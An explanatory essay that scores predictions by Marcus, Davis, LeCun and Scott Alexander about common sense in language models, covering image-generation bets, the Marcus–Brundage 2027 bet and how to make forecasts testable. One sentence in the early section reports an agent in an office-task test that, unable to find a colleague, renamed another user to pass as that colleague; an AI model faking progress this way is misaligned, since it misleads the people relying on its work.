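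Marcus and Davis conceded in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* (2025) that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but Davis had found new ones. An OpenAI model wrongly answered that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and it confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. Marcus and Davis also argued that physics simulation, the method behind video games, would not supply common sense because everyday situations rarely meet the conditions it needs. It works only when the task is prediction, the physical model and the measurements are accurate, and a precise answer is useful.

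In their essay, Marcus and Davis made one firm forecast, that AI agents "will not work well until major progress is made in common sense". They cited a test in which the best model, Claude 3.5, completed 24% of 175 office tasks. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed on a chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Marcus and Davis were more cautious about methods, writing that common sense "may" require wholesale changes in how researchers build AI.

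Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a 2022 interview, arguing that text alone would not teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. On this view, people rarely write down what everybody knows, so a larger model trained on more text would still miss it. Two years later, in an interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he contrasted models that could pass the bar exam with any ten-year-old, who can learn in one go to clear a table and fill the dishwasher.

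Chatbots have answered the table question easily since at least GPT-4 in 2023. LeCun had chosen a fact that he thought text could not convey, so his remark was wrong as he made it, even allowing that his example had become famous and that many newer models also train on images.

### Failures that the next model fixed

The blogger Scott Alexander saw a cycle in these arguments. A company releases a model, a critic finds trivial tasks it fails and attributes the failures to a lack of real intelligence, a bigger model does the tasks, and critics find new ones. To illustrate this, he reran Marcus's prompts on an updated GPT-3 in *My Bet* (2022). It passed five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked. It passed four of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, and he gave half credit for a fifth. For each prompt that GPT-2 had failed, he also tried a similar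 one of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's questions to the training data.

Fifteen prompts marked by one person with a stake in the result are a rough test, but the exercise exposed a flaw in the original questions. Marcus had asked GPT-2 to continue "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the updated GPT-3 answered "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but few Americans would announce that they speak fluent English. A model trained to continue text can give a likely continuation that would be marked wrong in a quiz. When Alexander reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 got it right.

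Marcus replied that the newer models were only better at matching word patterns and still lacked a model of the world. In a second post, Alexander questioned whether people have tidy world models either. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He also cited the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that a certain northern place always has snow. One man would not say what colour the bears there were because he had never seen them. Alexander suspects that brains start by predicting simple patterns and that logical reasoning develops out of deeper ones, but he is only about 50% confident in this theory.

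The comparison involves only one child, but it still counts against treating a single silly answer as proof that a system has no model of the world, because people give silly answers too. It doesn't show that language models will become as reliable as adults.

Alexander was right that the failures would disappear but only partly right about why. In his post *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, he expected the improvement to come mainly from larger networks. But Qwen3.5-27B, which has less than a sixth of GPT-3's parameters, beat GPT-5.4 on questions with hidden requirements. Better training fixed many mistakes without more parameters.

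### A bet about pictures

Alexander's best-known bet was about image generation. In June 2022 he wrote that slightly better models would fix the muddled pictures produced by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven with a key in its beak perches on a woman's shoulder. On 1 June 2025 the best available image model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail.

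Alexander writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that he declared victory after three months, but professional image raters at the company Surge disagreed, and he agreed to wait.

| Date | Image model | Prompts satisfied (of 5) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
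| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern, the agreed judge |

Vitor later commented under one of Marcus's posts that taking the best of ten pictures had made the task too easy. By the pass@k formula, a model that gets each picture right one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten, and a 99% chance of winning by satisfying three or more of the five prompts. With a single picture per prompt, its chance of winning would be 6%. The extra tries didn't matter, because GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try.

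The result refutes Vitor's view that only something like human-level AI could draw such scenes. It is weak evidence about common sense in language models, and even weaker evidence about small ones, because it came from large proprietary image systems.

### When success counts for nothing

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but did not accept that AI had mastered composition, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them directly. He asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He said he found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour.

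Marcus is right that success on five known examples doesn't show general ability. Alexander himself found a harder prompt that GPT-4o couldn't draw. But evidence that models lack this ability can also go out of date. Marcus cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that partly test composition. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, a result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

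A prediction is untestable if no result could count against it. The sliding-tile essay, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, comes close, because it rules out later success on its examples as evidence. Critics can also accidentally make a prediction untestable by searching for failures without limit. If a model gets one easy question in 1,000 wrong, a critic who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The claim that failures still exist is therefore true of almost any system, including any person.

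"Failures are still easy to find" is a better claim because it implies a rate. Marcus predicts that failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. His search gives a usable standard of about six failures an hour, each obvious to a teenager.

Alexander's side has the same problem, because anyone can answer each failure by promising that the next model will fix it. In 2022 Alexander avoided this by attaching probabilities and dates to his forecasts. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, doing better than a ten-year-old, for example. He gave a 40% chance that human-level AI would need no further major change of method, beyond additions such as sensors and larger inputs.

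### What Marcus and LeCun say in 2026

Marcus and Davis do not deny that reasoning models are good at mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes them on how proud successful scientists are of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard such models have reached. Their dispute is now about how far this ability extends.

In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus wrote that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of the proof checker Lean and synthetic data in a field where programs can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Mowshowitz partly addressed the failure rate in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reporting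 that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It solved or made progress on 372, about 9%.

Marcus called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the AI for months, and that they relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not carry over to much else. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

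That prediction fits small models well. VibeThinker-3B is strongest on tasks where a program can check the answer, and reinforcement learning on mathematics improved one 14B model's common sense only slightly. The Deep Blue comparison fits frontier models less well. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the general-purpose models that improved at mathematics also overtook people on SimpleBench's everyday questions.

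LeCun has left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems meant to predict what will happen in a physical environment. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that language models do well at programming and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. His evidence was that no robot does a new task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours.

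These examples are about acting in the world, whereas the 2022 table remark was about knowing a fact, which models did learn. A language model could answer every question about loading a dishwasher and still be unable to control a robot's hand, so LeCun's current claim may be right even though the earlier one was wrong.

### Marcus's bets

Marcus has offered several bets, including two to Elon Musk, who accepted neither. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Taylor judged Musk's prediction mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, so Marcus would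 probably have won the second bet.

In 2022 Marcus also offered Alexander a bet. Marcus predicted that if GPT-4 was GPT-3's design with more data, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, causal and other reasoning within a day of unrestricted access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus was right, as GPT-4's erratic answers about Alice's brother showed.

The bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is still open. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

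- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
- write biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-level books
- write Oscar-level screenplays
- make Nobel-level scientific discoveries
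- turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. For the proofs, it must convert all 20 papers. Judges may allow about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs to be more than 91% sure of winning to expect a gain.

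Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs AI to complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks. If it completes only one, it must also complete all seven others. AI could therefore pass the film, novel and video game tasks, which are the closest to common sense, and Marcus could still win. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance. On the same page, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would reach more than two of the achievements in another of his lists before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because the pass marks and deadlines differ.

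Taylor judged that Marcus's interim forecast, that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, was correct. Since then, the proof task has come closest to completion. The Riemann proof wouldn't count as an independent discovery under the bet's rules, because Alpöge's part in it was too large. Marcus also has a bet with Nathan Young on the robotaxi companies Waymo and Tesla, which is due to resolve in March 2027, according to Metaculus (2025).

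### The predictions scored

The table scores each prediction for small open-weight models and for frontier models.

| Prediction | Scope | Small open-weight models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that passes the Winograd challenge understands (Levesque, 2011) | What a test shows | Wrong | Wrong |
| Machines need cognitive models and reasoning tools to escape their failures (Marcus and Davis, 2019) | The whole method | Too vague | Too vague |
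| Language models are unreliable on common sense (Choi) | Models of the time | Right, and still largely true | Right then, much less true now |
| Text can't teach that an object moves with its table (LeCun, 2022) | Any model trained on text | Probably wrong | Wrong |
| The next GPT will still fail in many ways (Marcus, 2022) | The next model | Not about them, but true of them | Right |
| Agents won't work well without major progress in common sense (Marcus and Davis, 2025) | Later models | Partly right so far | Mostly wrong for software |
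| Failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2025) | Later image generators | Not about them | Open |
| Language models are a dead end (LeCun, 2026) | The whole method | Too vague | Too vague |
| A model will make few or no embarrassing errors before 2030 (Alexander, 66%) | Some future model | Not yet | Open, and close |

Whether the prediction about agents was right depends on the kind of work. On the software tasks in DeepSWE, the best proprietary models succeed far more often than they fail, while Qwen3.8-27B still fails more than half. If Marcus and Davis said that the frontier models improved because they gained common sense, no result could prove their forecast wrong, since any agent that worked well would count as having gained it.

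The score for small models on LeCun's remark is inferred from the car wash questions. Small models often get these wrong, but mostly because they fail to use a fact they have, whereas LeCun predicted that they would lack the fact itself.

The predictions in *Rebooting AI* are hard to judge for a different reason. Models that call Lean or write programs use "powerful tools for reasoning", so Marcus can count them as support. Alexander can also count them as support, because they are successors of GPT-3. Unless both say beforehand how much of the work a tool must do, each can claim to have been right.

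### How to restate a prediction so it can be scored

A prediction needs a date, a named set of models, a rule for choosing the questions and a failure rate that would prove it wrong. It also needs a human score on the same questions, because the public did badly on the car wash question.

Marcus's forecast for 2027 could be restated as a test of language models. On 31 December 2027, ten volunteers with no ties to AI companies would each spend an hour with a model, writing plain-text questions that need no specialist knowledge. A question would count as a failure if at least 19 of 20 adults answer it correctly and the model gets it wrong in at least eight of ten attempts. The prediction would be right if the volunteers find an average of at least six failures each. Repeating each question ten times screens out occasional errors, since a model that errs on one attempt in five would get at least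 eight of ten wrong on only about one question in 13,000. The organisers would run the test once on the strongest public model and once on the strongest open-weight model with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Marcus would give a probability for each.

Testing LeCun's remark requires a model trained only on text. After the model's weights were public, testers would write 200 questions about objects that someone pushes, tips, stacks or carries. Half would ask about a physical fact directly, and half would describe an errand in which the fact matters but isn't mentioned. If the model scored within five points of adults on the direct questions, LeCun would be wrong about what text can teach. If it fell far behind them only on the errands, that would support the weaker claim that models know such facts but don't reliably use them.
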